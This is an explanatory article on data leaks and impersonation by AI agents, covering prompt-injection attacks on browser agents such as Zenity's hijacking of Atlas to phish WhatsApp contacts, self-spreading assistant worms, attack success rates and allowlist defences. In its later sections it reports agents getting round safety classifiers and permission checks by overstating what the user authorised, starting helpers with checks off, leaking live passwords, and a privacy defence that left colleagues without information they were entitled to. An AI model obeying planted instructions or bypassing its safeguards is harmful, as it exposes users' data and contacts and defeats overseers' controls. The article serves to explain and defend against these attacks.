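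An agent can leak data without sending a message if an attacker can open the place where it saves its results. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a conference demonstration in which Cowork saved its results to the user's own online storage, as it normally does, but the attacker had already broken into that storage. Cowork had access to the user's private Gmail account, which the attacker did not, and its results included a password and a credit card number. This attack is less alarming than PromptArmor's because the attacker first needed a foothold in the user's work account. But it worked for about two months, and a rule about recipients would not have caught it.

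To judge whether a message is safe, a designer has to know what the recipient's software loads automatically and who else can read the message where it arrives. The agent's software may be unable to find out either of these things.

### Outsiders who simply ask

All the attacks described so far used planted instructions. But when an agent answers mail for its user, an outsider may just ask it for private information.

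Shim, Karim and colleagues studied this situation in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026). In one of their scenarios, a woman's agent knows about a man's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife wants to find out what it is. She can write to the agent as often as she likes and adapt her messages to its answers, but she can't tamper with its tools or see its instructions. The main tests used 105 such scenarios, each run three times in simulated office programs.

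The researchers started from defences that an earlier project, SPR, had developed by repeatedly pitting simulated attackers against simulated agents. These defences are written instructions to the model. One of them says that when a request for information arrives, the agent must check who sent it, ask the person whom the information concerns for consent, and wait for a reply from that person's own account. With this procedure in place, outsiders who invented emergencies or faked the consent obtained only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items.

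Shim and colleagues then tried three other approaches, in which an outsider presents the disclosure as a contribution to shared work, learns facts from what the agent leaves unchanged, or splits the request and the disclosure between two channels. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked under the strict procedure, under a simpler SPR instruction to verify consent, and under FlowSeal, their own defence. The last row shows how often the agent completed harmless tasks.

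| | Simple consent rule | Strict procedure | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented emergencies and faked consent | 3.4–3.6% | 1.9–3.0% | 0–0.3% |
| Disclosure as shared work | 31.8% | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Disclosure by leaving things unchanged | 54.7% | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure in separate channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9% | 44.7% | 72.4% |

The strict procedure failed at its first step. It applies only "when a request for information is received", and the model decides whether that has happened. If the outsider's message looks like ordinary teamwork, the model doesn't treat it as a request and never starts the procedure. The outsider can influence this decision because they write much of the text it is based on.

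This may explain why the more elaborate instructions did worse. Shim and colleagues note that the simple rule required consent before any outgoing action, which gave it an advantage when the request and the disclosure were in separate channels. A further round of automated refinement barely helped, as 39.7% to 69.7% of items still leaked under the three new approaches.

Under FlowSeal, the model still does its work but cannot decide whether the privacy check applies. Ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares something. The code uses labels on the data to track which protected records the agent has read, and it checks whether the destination may receive them. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This second model never receives the conversation, so the outsider has far less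 opportunity to mislead it. When the researchers switched off the interception but kept the rest of FlowSeal, leakage under the shared-work approach rose from 0.5% to 28.4%.

The low leak rates came partly from caution. In a further test, where the person concerned was willing to consent and sharing was the right thing to do, agents with FlowSeal passed on 32.7% of the information, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents with the other defences tested. This was largely because the FlowSeal agents asked for consent less often. An office using such a system would have fewer leaks, but more colleagues would be waiting for information they were entitled to.

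These tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may recognise more of these approaches, so the exact percentages will soon be out of date. The weakness in the procedure should last longer, because a better model still has to judge a situation that the outsider has described. With all three models, the strict procedure leaked between 52.2% and 61.9% of items under the shared-work approach, while FlowSeal leaked less than 2%.

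In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker, an earlier defence in which a model reviews what the agent is about to share. The agent leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items with PrivacyChecker and none with FlowSeal. PrivacyChecker could only give advice to the agent, which could ignore it. The advice was also unreliable, because PrivacyChecker approved disclosures as coordination of medical treatment, a description it had taken from the attacker's page.

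FlowSeal has gaps too. A person or an automatic process has to register the sensitive records and their owners beforehand, and the separate model sometimes misses a protected fact in reworded text. The researchers also did not test prompt injection because they assumed other defences would handle it.

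## How can an attacker write to a user's contacts as that user?

FlowSeal and similar defences protect private records, so a fraudulent message to the user's sister can get past them if it contains no such records. She has little reason to doubt the message because it comes from the user's real account.

### A real account instead of a forged one

Anyone can write a false name in the "From" line of an email, so email providers check where each message came from. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail (a standard called SPF), and those servers add a digital signature to each message (DKIM). The owner also publishes a DMARC record, which specifies how the recipient's provider should handle mail that fails these checks. Forged mail sent from another server will usually fail them.

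An email sent by a misled agent passes sender authentication checks because it comes from the user's real account and the user's provider signs it as usual. These checks establish only which domain sent a message, so they can't show who decided to send it. The impersonation is even more convincing on WhatsApp, where the message comes from the user's phone number and appears directly below the last real conversation.

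An attacker who steals a user's password can also write as that user, but the theft is easier to notice. Signing in from an unfamiliar computer may set off a warning or require a code from the user's phone. An agent works in a session that the user has already opened, so there is no new login to detect. Changing the password afterwards does not hinder the attacker, who never had it. Recipients who check the sender's address, as they are usually advised to do, will be reassured because it is the user's real address.

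### Why a browser agent inherits every open account

After a user logs in to a website, the browser keeps a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends with later requests so that the site recognises the user. The browser's same-origin policy stops a page from one site reading the pages of another, so a recipe page in one tab can't read the user's mail in the next. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes each site as a separate trust zone whose private data this policy should keep isolated.

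An older attack, cross-site request forgery, exploited a gap in the policy. A malicious page could not read the user's mail, but it could make the browser send a request to the mail site with the user's cookie attached. Websites closed the gap by requiring requests to include a secret value that appears only in their own pages, where the malicious page can't read it.

Neither protection stops an agent that operates the browser. The agent reads the recipe page, switches to the mail tab and presses the site's own "send" button, so the mail site receives a valid cookie and the right secret value. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls such an agent "a single actor that spans every tab at once". Vendors present the same property as a benefit. OpenAI wrote that the agent in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, could work on a user's tasks "using the same space, context, and data".

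Researchers at the University of Washington examined seven browsers of this kind and found that four gave attackers ways around the same-origin policy. They carried out an attack on Atlas in which one website took information from another site embedded in it, and found conditions that would allow similar attacks in Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet.

A user who asks a browser agent for help with a newsletter also gives it access to their mailbox, chat accounts and anything else that is open. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* advises people not to sign in to their main mailbox, GitHub or cloud services in an AI browser. This would work, but it removes much of the reason to use one.

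### How Atlas messaged a victim's WhatsApp contacts

OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025. Two days later, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reported fears that attackers could turn its assistant against its users. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) credited OpenAI with serious effort but remained sceptical of browser agents in general. He expected to learn over the next few months how well the protections worked. In December, OpenAI shipped an update that included a model trained against newly discovered attacks.

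Zenity reported an attack on Atlas to OpenAI on 11 January 2026 and presented it that August at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. In the test, Zenity planted a comment in a thread on the social network X. A user reading the thread asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned there, and the comment led Atlas to a page Zenity controlled. Atlas then opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it.

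Four safeguards stood in the way:

- A classifier judged whether each page looked malicious. It recognised Zenity's first attempt, a plain page of instructions that had been enough to mislead Comet, and Atlas refused to continue.
- A second classifier looked for prompt injection in the text of the page.
- A third judged whether the user really intended to act on a sensitive site. At first it stopped Atlas at WhatsApp, and a coloured ribbon in the browser turned red.
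- Atlas's standing instructions told the model to ask the user for confirmation before sending a message.

All four safeguards depended on a model's judgement of the situation, and Zenity eventually made the hostile steps look like part of the user's request. The ribbon stayed red while the messages went out, so Atlas had classified WhatsApp as sensitive, but by then the classification no longer stopped anything. The user had no chance to refuse because the model was responsible for requesting confirmation and didn't do so.

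Zenity calls this a zero-click attack. As with EchoLeak, the label is accurate but leaves out some conditions. The victim had to be logged in to WhatsApp Web and give Atlas a task involving that particular thread. Zenity Labs gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it was.

A second attack began the same way and took Atlas to Amazon, where it filled the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Here it met a limit written in ordinary code, which prevented the agent from pressing the final purchase button. Zenity spent a couple of days on this limit and never broke it. But Amazon has a shopping assistant of its own, Rufus, which can place orders. Atlas asked Rufus to complete the purchase, and Rufus did, taking the request to come from the customer. (It then described the order, a tablet, as an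 Xbox.)

The Amazon case is also impersonation, though the recipient was an AI assistant, Rufus. It was reasonable for Rufus to accept the request because it came from the customer's own logged-in session. OpenAI's limit covered one button in one agent, and OpenAI can't control what other companies' assistants do for someone who appears to be their customer.

### The other four browsers

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* summarises attacks on five browser agents. Each attack starts from ordinary content. The table gives one example for each of the other four agents.

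| Browser agent | Where the agent met false or hostile content | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | An email, when the user asked for a summary of the inbox | The user's Gmail leaked, an outsider gained access to the whole Google Drive, and the Slack, X and Claude accounts were taken over |
| Comet (Perplexity) | A calendar invitation, when the user asked to accept it | Files on the computer leaked, and the attacker took over the user's password manager |
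| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | False entries in the browser history | The agent deleted live servers in the user's cloud account |
| Copilot in Edge (Microsoft) | False entries in the browser history | The user's browsing history leaked |

Only the attack on Atlas sent messages to the victim's contacts, but the one on Claude could cause the same harm for longer. Someone who controls a Slack account can read colleagues' replies and keep writing to them long after the agent has finished its task. This attack also worked in the mode where Claude asks before acting. In another case on Atlas, false history entries led the agent to add an outsider to a private GitHub repository. The agent messaged no contacts, but it again acted in the user's name, this time to grant access.

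Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, said that Atlas had the most safeguards of the browsers tested and that the others were more vulnerable, according to Antipov (2026), in *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?*. Zenity has a commercial interest in describing the problem as one that vendors can't patch, because it sells security for AI agents, and it announced $125 million in new funding that same week, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. Still, the University of Washington study found the same weakness in the separation between sites, and Google calls indirect prompt injection, which arrives through web pages and other content, the primary new threat to all browsers of this type.

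### Did the vendors fix it?

Zenity told all five vendors before it published. It told Perplexity first, on 22 October 2025, according to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*. Perplexity blocked the agent's access to local files, and on 13 February 2026 Zenity confirmed that its demonstrated attack no longer worked. Zenity also got past the block twice by other routes. Anthropic received reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classed them as "informative", a label for reports that a company notes but does not treat as flaws it must fix. CTech writes that some of the five vendors issued fixes and others considered the behaviour intended, but it does not give every company's response.

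Accounts differ on how far OpenAI has fixed Atlas. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* states at the top that the Atlas and Claude findings "remain unpatched", but its text says only that Atlas has no easy patch. Zenity Labs writes that OpenAI acknowledged the report on 17 February and that there is no patch, because the agent's whole purpose is to read content and act on it. According to Antipov, however, OpenAI confirmed that it later strengthened Atlas's defences and extended the same measures to the ChatGPT app's browser functions.

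Both accounts can be true. An ordinary patch removes a particular fault, so the attack fails every time afterwards. Better classifiers and further training only make an attack less likely to succeed, and the agent can still open WhatsApp and write to everyone there. Zenity Labs mentions no retest after OpenAI's changes, so its August demonstration is poor evidence about the strengthened version. OpenAI doesn't name the measures in its statement, as Antipov relays it, so outsiders have little to check.

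Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which companies use to build agents for their staff. When an employee clicked on a malicious link, it created an agent that the attacker controlled, with the employee's access and with approvals switched off. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it within four days. An ordinary patch was enough because a link should never be able to create an agent without confirmation, so OpenAI could forbid this outright. Forbidding a browser agent to send messages would remove a feature that people want.

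OpenAI closed Atlas on 9 August, days after the talk, but Stan (2026) had already reported the decision a month earlier in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*. The report described the closure as part of a wider cut in side projects and said the agent would move to the ChatGPT desktop app. By October, ChatGPT's extension for Chrome could read open tabs and operate websites, with messaging among its uses, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026). An agent could therefore still write from a user's logged-in accounts after Atlas closed.

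### Messages in a company's name

Attackers can also impersonate organisations. In 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire, of the security company Intigriti, drew attention to customer-service chatbots that sent mail from a company's own address. If an outsider can influence what such a chatbot writes and to whom, they can exploit the company's reputation without accessing any employee's account. The company's servers sign the message, and a customer who checks the address will see that it is the company's.

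A list of approved recipients helps little here because a support chatbot's job is to write to people the company has never dealt with. The company could instead have the chatbot write only to addresses whose owners have confirmed them, or send only fixed wording with a few blanks to fill in. Fixed wording gives an attacker almost no control over the message, but also makes the chatbot much less useful for answering questions.

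A false message can be more persuasive inside a company because colleagues expect instructions from one another. For example, SalesBleed let outsiders post phishing messages in a company's Slack. Employees who have learned to distrust outside email may not distrust Slack messages.

### Messages that spread from one assistant to the next

In Zenity's test, the messages went to people. But a growing number of recipients have assistants that read their messages, and an assistant can also fall for a false message. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, reports on research in which the phishing victim was an agent.

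Such an attack can spread from one assistant to another. Suppose a message misleads an assistant into sending its user's contacts a text that contains the same instruction. If a contact's assistant follows that instruction, it writes to its own user's contacts, and so on. Security researchers call a program that copies itself from machine to machine a worm.

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built email assistants in a laboratory and attacked them with Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988. They showed that a message could make an assistant leak personal data or send spam, and also pass the message on. The models they used are long out of date, but assistants that read strangers' mail and can write replies have since become a common product.

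Later work has shown parts of the chain in products that people use. The security company Radware found a set of weaknesses in ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent, that could let a planted instruction stay in the assistant's memory and spread "like a worm", according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Radware said that OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025. For a message to work, the recipient's assistant must also read it without much help from the recipient. SafeBreach Labs' research on this step, published in June 2026, looked at Gemini and phone notifications and found that an incoming WhatsApp message could make the assistant leak data. Zenity's attack on Atlas, which Antipov compares to a chain letter, showed the sending step by messaging every contact. It did not spread beyond them, and like Morris II and ZombieAgent, it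 was a demonstration by researchers.

As in an epidemic, such a message would spread widely if each misled assistant misled more than one other on average, and would die out if the average were below one. That average is the number of contacts an assistant writes to, multiplied by the share of those contacts who have an assistant able to read and send messages, and by the share of those assistants that follow the instruction.

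Suppose each user has 200 contacts, one in 20 of those contacts has a suitable assistant, and these assistants resist a malicious message 95% of the time. Each compromised assistant then compromises 200 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.5, others on average, and the outbreak fades. If half the contacts have such assistants, the average rises to 5. Better models may therefore not be enough if the number of assistants grows faster than their resistance. Limiting each assistant to ten recipients would reduce the average from 5 to 0.25, without anyone having to judge whether a message is genuine. Real outbreaks would be less regular, because friends share many of the same contacts, which slows the spread, and many assistants run on the same few models, so a message that misleads one is likely to mislead others.

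### What the recipient can do

Because the sender's address no longer proves that the user wrote a message, one proposal is to mark messages sent by an agent. A recipient who sees the mark on an urgent request for money could phone the user before paying. The software that sends the message would have to add the mark, because an attacker who misled the model could make it leave the mark out.

Messaging services would find it difficult to mark messages sent by a browser agent. When an agent presses "send" in WhatsApp Web, WhatsApp receives much the same request as when a person does, so it would need the agent's vendor to identify the agent. Every vendor would have to cooperate, including the makers of free software that users can alter, or unmarked messages would look more trustworthy than they are. A mark also wouldn't show whether the agent had been hijacked. If most of a friend's messages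 about dinner plans carry the mark, people will soon stop noticing it.

Checking through another channel is more reliable, if the agent can't use that channel too. A recipient who doubts a WhatsApp message and asks by email might get a reply from the same agent, because the user may be logged in to both. A phone call or a conversation in person avoids this problem. For payments, a company can require a second employee to approve any change of bank details, however genuine the request appears. These measures also protect against ordinary account theft, but people won't phone to confirm every routine message.

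An assistant that reads mail for a recipient needs a stricter rule, because it may act before the recipient has seen anything. It could follow instructions only from known contacts, a distinction similar to the one in GitHub's lockdown mode. This keeps out strangers who write under their own names, but a friend's hijacked agent still gets through because it writes from the friend's account. Under David C's rule, a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is reading. That limits the damage only as far as the user has limited what friends may do. For example, an assistant that forwards documents to any colleague who asks will also forward them to a colleague's hijacked agent.

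## How often do these attacks succeed, and have criminals used them?

The estimate of how far a hostile message could spread assumed that assistants resist 95% of such messages. Developers measure actual resistance by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal under stated test conditions. The rate depends heavily on those conditions. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published rates of 0% and 78.6% in the same document.

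### What an attack success rate depends on

A typical test gives an agent an ordinary job in a simulated office or browser, such as summarising a mailbox, and plants an instruction in something the agent will read. The testers then check whether the agent followed it. The success rate is lower when they set a more demanding goal for the attack. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the planted text must make the model reveal private details from a conversation the attacker has never seen, and it must work on many conversations. Google considers this harder than provoking general misbehaviour.

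The setting in which the agent works can matter even more. The news site VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, the test report Anthropic published with the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

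An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1%, this chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches about 63% at the 100th. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who sends emails automatically can make 1,000 attempts with almost no extra effort, which raises the chance to about 63% again.

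Real attempts are rarely independent. If they were, the 17.8% attack success rate against Opus 4.6 would rise to 86% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Evidently, attacks failed in some test situations however often they were repeated, while in others they succeeded quickly. Assuming independence can therefore overstate how much repeated attempts help an attacker against a single target.

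Even a low success rate can harm many users if an attacker has many targets. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which threatens every agent that summarises it. If 100,000 agents read such a message and 0.1% of them follow its instructions, 100 users lose data.

Success rates also depend on whether the attacker adapts. A fixed list of attacks, replayed against each new model, may measure little more than whether the developer has seen the list. An adaptive attacker rewrites the attack based on how the model responds. In 2025, Google's researchers tested both their own and other people's defences on Gemini. The trade site SecurityBrief reported that the simpler defences sharply reduced the success of fixed attacks but worked less well against adaptive ones. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that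 resistant models have mostly learned to recognise familiar attacks.

The success of an attack also depends on how it reaches the agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low success rate for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher rates for those that arrived through tools and outside content. The higher rates are the relevant ones for data leaks, because the person typing into the chat is normally the user whose data is at stake.

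Testers can attack the model alone or the whole product with its filters running. For Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Safeguards can change which model an attacker faces. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that look for dangerous requests, such as those about biological weapons or hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, it can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Anthropic kept this arrangement on during its prompt-injection tests because users will encounter it in the product. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that every successful attack in the card's tests ran on the older model. If so, Fable 5.1 itself resists attacks better than the published rates suggest, but users can't be sure it will be the model that handles their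 requests. paddo also reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

### Results for recent models

The security company Gray Swan runs the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, the closest thing to a common measure for Anthropic's models. Gray Swan built it with model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its 37 scenarios come from public competitions in which people tried to make leading models leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money.

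After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5, released in July 2026, according to The Decoder. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on this benchmark, so its rate would be below 2.0% if the test stayed the same.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that no attack on the model succeeded in a separate browser test with 129 scenarios. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem in browsers.

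A result of zero out of 129 does not mean the true rate is zero. If 2.3% of all comparable situations were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still miss every one of them about one time in 20, so the test can't rule out a rate of that size, even for situations much like its own. An attacker can also look for situations unlike those tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same point in general terms in a note on its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

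Anthropic has also reported a far higher success rate for browser use. Before safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded across 129 browser environments, according to another VentureBeat article. The zero for Opus 5 is for the model running in Anthropic's own software, so safeguards may explain part of the gap and better training the rest.

VentureBeat compares Anthropic's 31.5% with OpenAI's result for GPT-5.5 to show how easily such numbers mislead. OpenAI publishes a robustness score, for which higher is better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. That is less than an eighth of Anthropic's figure, but the two results can't be used to rank the models because the tests were different. OpenAI used known attacks on a single surface, while Anthropic's attacker adapted in real time on four. Anthropic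 also paid outsiders to attack the model live for a week. Google's model card for Gemini 3 listed prompt injection among the risks it mitigates but gave no number.

Tests that run the same attacks on several models are more useful for choosing between them. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) lists models from five companies on one such test. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers another Gray Swan test, Agent Red Teaming (ART), with 14 models and 19 scenarios. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports the Fable 5 card's results for adaptive attacks on two of Anthropic's models, with 200 attempts per scenario. Each row of the table is one test, so readers can compare figures only within a row.

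| Test | Attack success rates |
|---|---|
| IPI benchmark, after 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Fable 5: 2.8%; Mythos 5: 2.6%; Opus 5: 2.0% |
| LivePI, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 29.6%; GLM-5: 27.8%; GPT-5.3-Codex: 27.2%; Kimi K2.5: 16.6%; Claude Opus 4.6: 10.7% |
| ART, after 100 attempts | Most vulnerable Gemini model: 75.6%; Claude Mythos Preview: 4.8% |
| Adaptive attacks in coding | Opus 4.8: 2.09%; Fable 5: 0.41% |

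(The notes on ART are inconsistent about Mythos Preview. They call its rate after 100 attempts "near-zero" in one place and give 4.8% in another.)

A company choosing a model for an agent could have cut the attack success rate on LivePI by almost two thirds by picking the most resistant of the five. Among Anthropic's models, newer ones did better. All the models in the table are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the table shows a trend but not the rates for the strongest models of late 2026.

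### Is it enough to stop 99% of attacks?

Willison's "failing grade" for stopping 95% of attacks applies to 99% as well. Fixing an ordinary software flaw closes it to every attacker, but a model that resists 99% of attacks leaves a way in for anyone willing to search. Willison (2025) quoted the security writer Bruce Schneier that August: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Models have become much more resistant since then, but a lower success rate is not the guarantee that Schneier and Willison are asking for.

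In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams and social engineering on the web. Banks and shops don't expect to eliminate scams, so they try to limit the losses. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, describes how OpenAI hopes to do the same. The company trained a model to act as an attacker by rewarding it for attacks that worked in simulation. This model could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI uses these discoveries to strengthen the agent before criminals find the same weaknesses.

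Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". Eriksen wants much clearer limits on what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. Until then, Eriksen thinks it is reasonable to doubt that AI browsers are worth the risk for everyday users.

Developers say they don't rely on the model's resistance alone. In many of its products, Anthropic inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Its coding agent, Claude Code, also uses a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous. Google adds fixed rules to its office products, such as asking the user for confirmation, checking web addresses and limiting which tools may follow one another. Staff can tighten these rules quickly when a new attack appears, without retraining a model. According to the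 security site Penligent, OpenAI's guidance of March 2026 similarly calls for designing the system so that a successful manipulation does limited damage.

An extra layer of defense helps only if it stops attacks that the other layers miss. If one filter misses a tenth of attacks and a second, independent filter also misses a tenth, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. If both miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat its two layers independently, because one inspects data coming in and the other inspects actions going out. Placing them at different points should help, but it doesn't make them independent, because an attacker can design an attack with both in mind. Zenity's attack on Atlas got past three classifiers.

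By Willison's account of the three conditions, removing one of them prevents theft even when the model is completely fooled. A classifier only makes each attack less likely to succeed. That helps against a criminal who sends the same message to many people and moves on, because cutting the success rate from 5.5% to 2.0% would spare more than half of the victims. It helps much less when an attacker has singled out a journalist or a finance director and will keep trying for months. The dispute is partly about which of these attackers a product should be built to withstand, and a mailbox agent sold to the general public will face both.

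### Demonstrations and attacks in earnest

The attacks described in the earlier sections were all researchers' demonstrations, and researchers keep producing more. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents in about ten days in July. One of them, at Manifold Security, found that any other extension in the user's browser could hijack Claude for Chrome and make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Anthropic's extension waited for a click before starting one of its built-in tasks, but didn't check that the click came from the user. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data silently.

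This failure was in the software around the model, so training the model to distrust web pages would not have prevented it, and tests that plant instructions in web pages would not have found it. The rate at which attacks on a model succeed is therefore a poor estimate of the risk of a product built on that model.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported on 13 August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents, though this doesn't show that they have robbed anyone with them. Ready-made tools matter because they remove the need for skill. Zenity's researchers had to get past several safeguards to make Atlas send its messages, and few criminals would take that trouble if they had to start from nothing. A packaged attack can also be tried on many people with little effort, so even a low success rate can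 produce many victims.

There is much less evidence of actual victims. Nothing published on EchoLeak, SearchLeak or SalesBleed shows that anyone exploited them. This may be because there were few victims or none. In all three cases the vendor had fixed the flaw by the time the details came out, so a criminal who learned of the attack from the news was too late. Criminals may also have less reason to use these attacks because ordinary phishing still works and doesn't require the victim to have an agent with the right permissions.

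The other explanation is that victims don't notice. In the "Silent Egress" experiment, checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of successful attacks, and in SearchLeak the traffic went to Bing. Even victims who notice a theft may not connect it to their assistant. If a thief empties an account using a login code that an assistant leaked, the bank's investigators will see a familiar kind of fraud and have no particular reason to check what the assistant had been summarising.

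Companies could reduce this uncertainty by recording every tool call an agent makes and the text it read beforehand. Without these records, a vendor that reports finding no exploitation may have missed it. The lack of confirmed victims is some evidence against widespread theft, since many thieves using the same tool would probably leave a pattern, but it is only weak evidence against a few careful attacks on chosen people.

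### Leaks that nobody planned

Agents also leak real data without any attacker. In *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, Udinmwen (2026) reported such a case on 22 November. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find a configuration file. It then read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and which often include passwords. The leak exposed live passwords for production systems (those a company's business runs on) and access tokens for HR systems.

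A coding agent can transmit a secret just by reading it, because the software usually sends the agent's context to the model provider's servers. The secret may also appear in logs and in the agent's answers, where people without access to the original file can see it.

The assistant in this case read entire configuration files repeatedly, over ten sessions. Udinmwen attributes such repetition to agents' lack of institutional memory, which leads them to ignore past warnings. An agent usually starts a new session without the previous one in its context, so a warning helps only if someone has added it to the instructions the agent receives every session. The assistant admitted the leak, but this didn't help because by then the company's only real remedy was to replace the passwords.

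Agents also sometimes get around protections to finish a task. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, at times by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, or fewer than 100 in every million. The model was trying to complete the user's task and had no separate aim. In safety tests during 2026, agents also reached systems outside their test environments without anyone prompting them to.

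An attack success rate includes only harm that an attacker intended, so it leaves out all of this. In the November case, keeping live passwords off the machine where the assistant worked would have protected them, but training the model to refuse strangers' instructions would not have, because no stranger had given it any.

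## How do lists of permitted domains stop leaks, and why have they failed?

Training makes an agent less likely to try to send private data to a stranger. An allowlist acts after the agent has tried, by blocking every destination that isn't on a list of permitted ones. It works the same way whether an attacker's text or the agent's own mistake caused the attempt.

### A single route out

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes how such a list works in practice. The agent's commands run inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that the operating system enforces. On Linux, the sandbox has no connection to the user's network. A command inside it can contact only a proxy, which is a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for it. Suppose a command needs a file from "files.example":

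1. The command asks the proxy for a connection to files.example.
2. The proxy compares that name with the allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses or waits for someone to approve it.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses to connect if the name leads only back to the user's own machine, where private services may be running.
4. The proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions.
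5. If the site responds with a redirect to another host, the command has to ask the proxy for a new connection, and the comparison starts again.

This order also guards against leaks through name lookups, which could deliver private data by themselves in SalesBleed. The sandbox blocks the protocol that ordinary lookups use, so a command can't look up names itself. The proxy does the lookups instead, and only for names that have passed the comparison.

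Docker's *Network policies* describes a similar proxy for agents that run in Docker's sandboxes. An entry for "example.com" covers only that exact name, so "api.example.com" needs its own entry. By default, the proxy permits the whole public internet and blocks only private networks. This protects a company's internal servers from the agent but doesn't stop the agent from leaking data to a stranger's website. The page calls this permissive setting "allowlist mode" and the strict one "denylist mode", the reverse of normal usage, so administrators who want the strict setting could choose the wrong one.

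The browser's counterpart is the content security policy, which a website sends with a page. The policy can have separate lists for pictures, scripts and other material. The browser checks a picture's address against the list for pictures before loading it, and again after a redirect. The policy governs what the page loads by itself, so a user can still click a link to any site.

A chatbot that fetches pages and displays pictures needs both kinds of list, because the browser's requests for pictures don't pass through the vendor's proxy.

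### Why persuasion does not change the result

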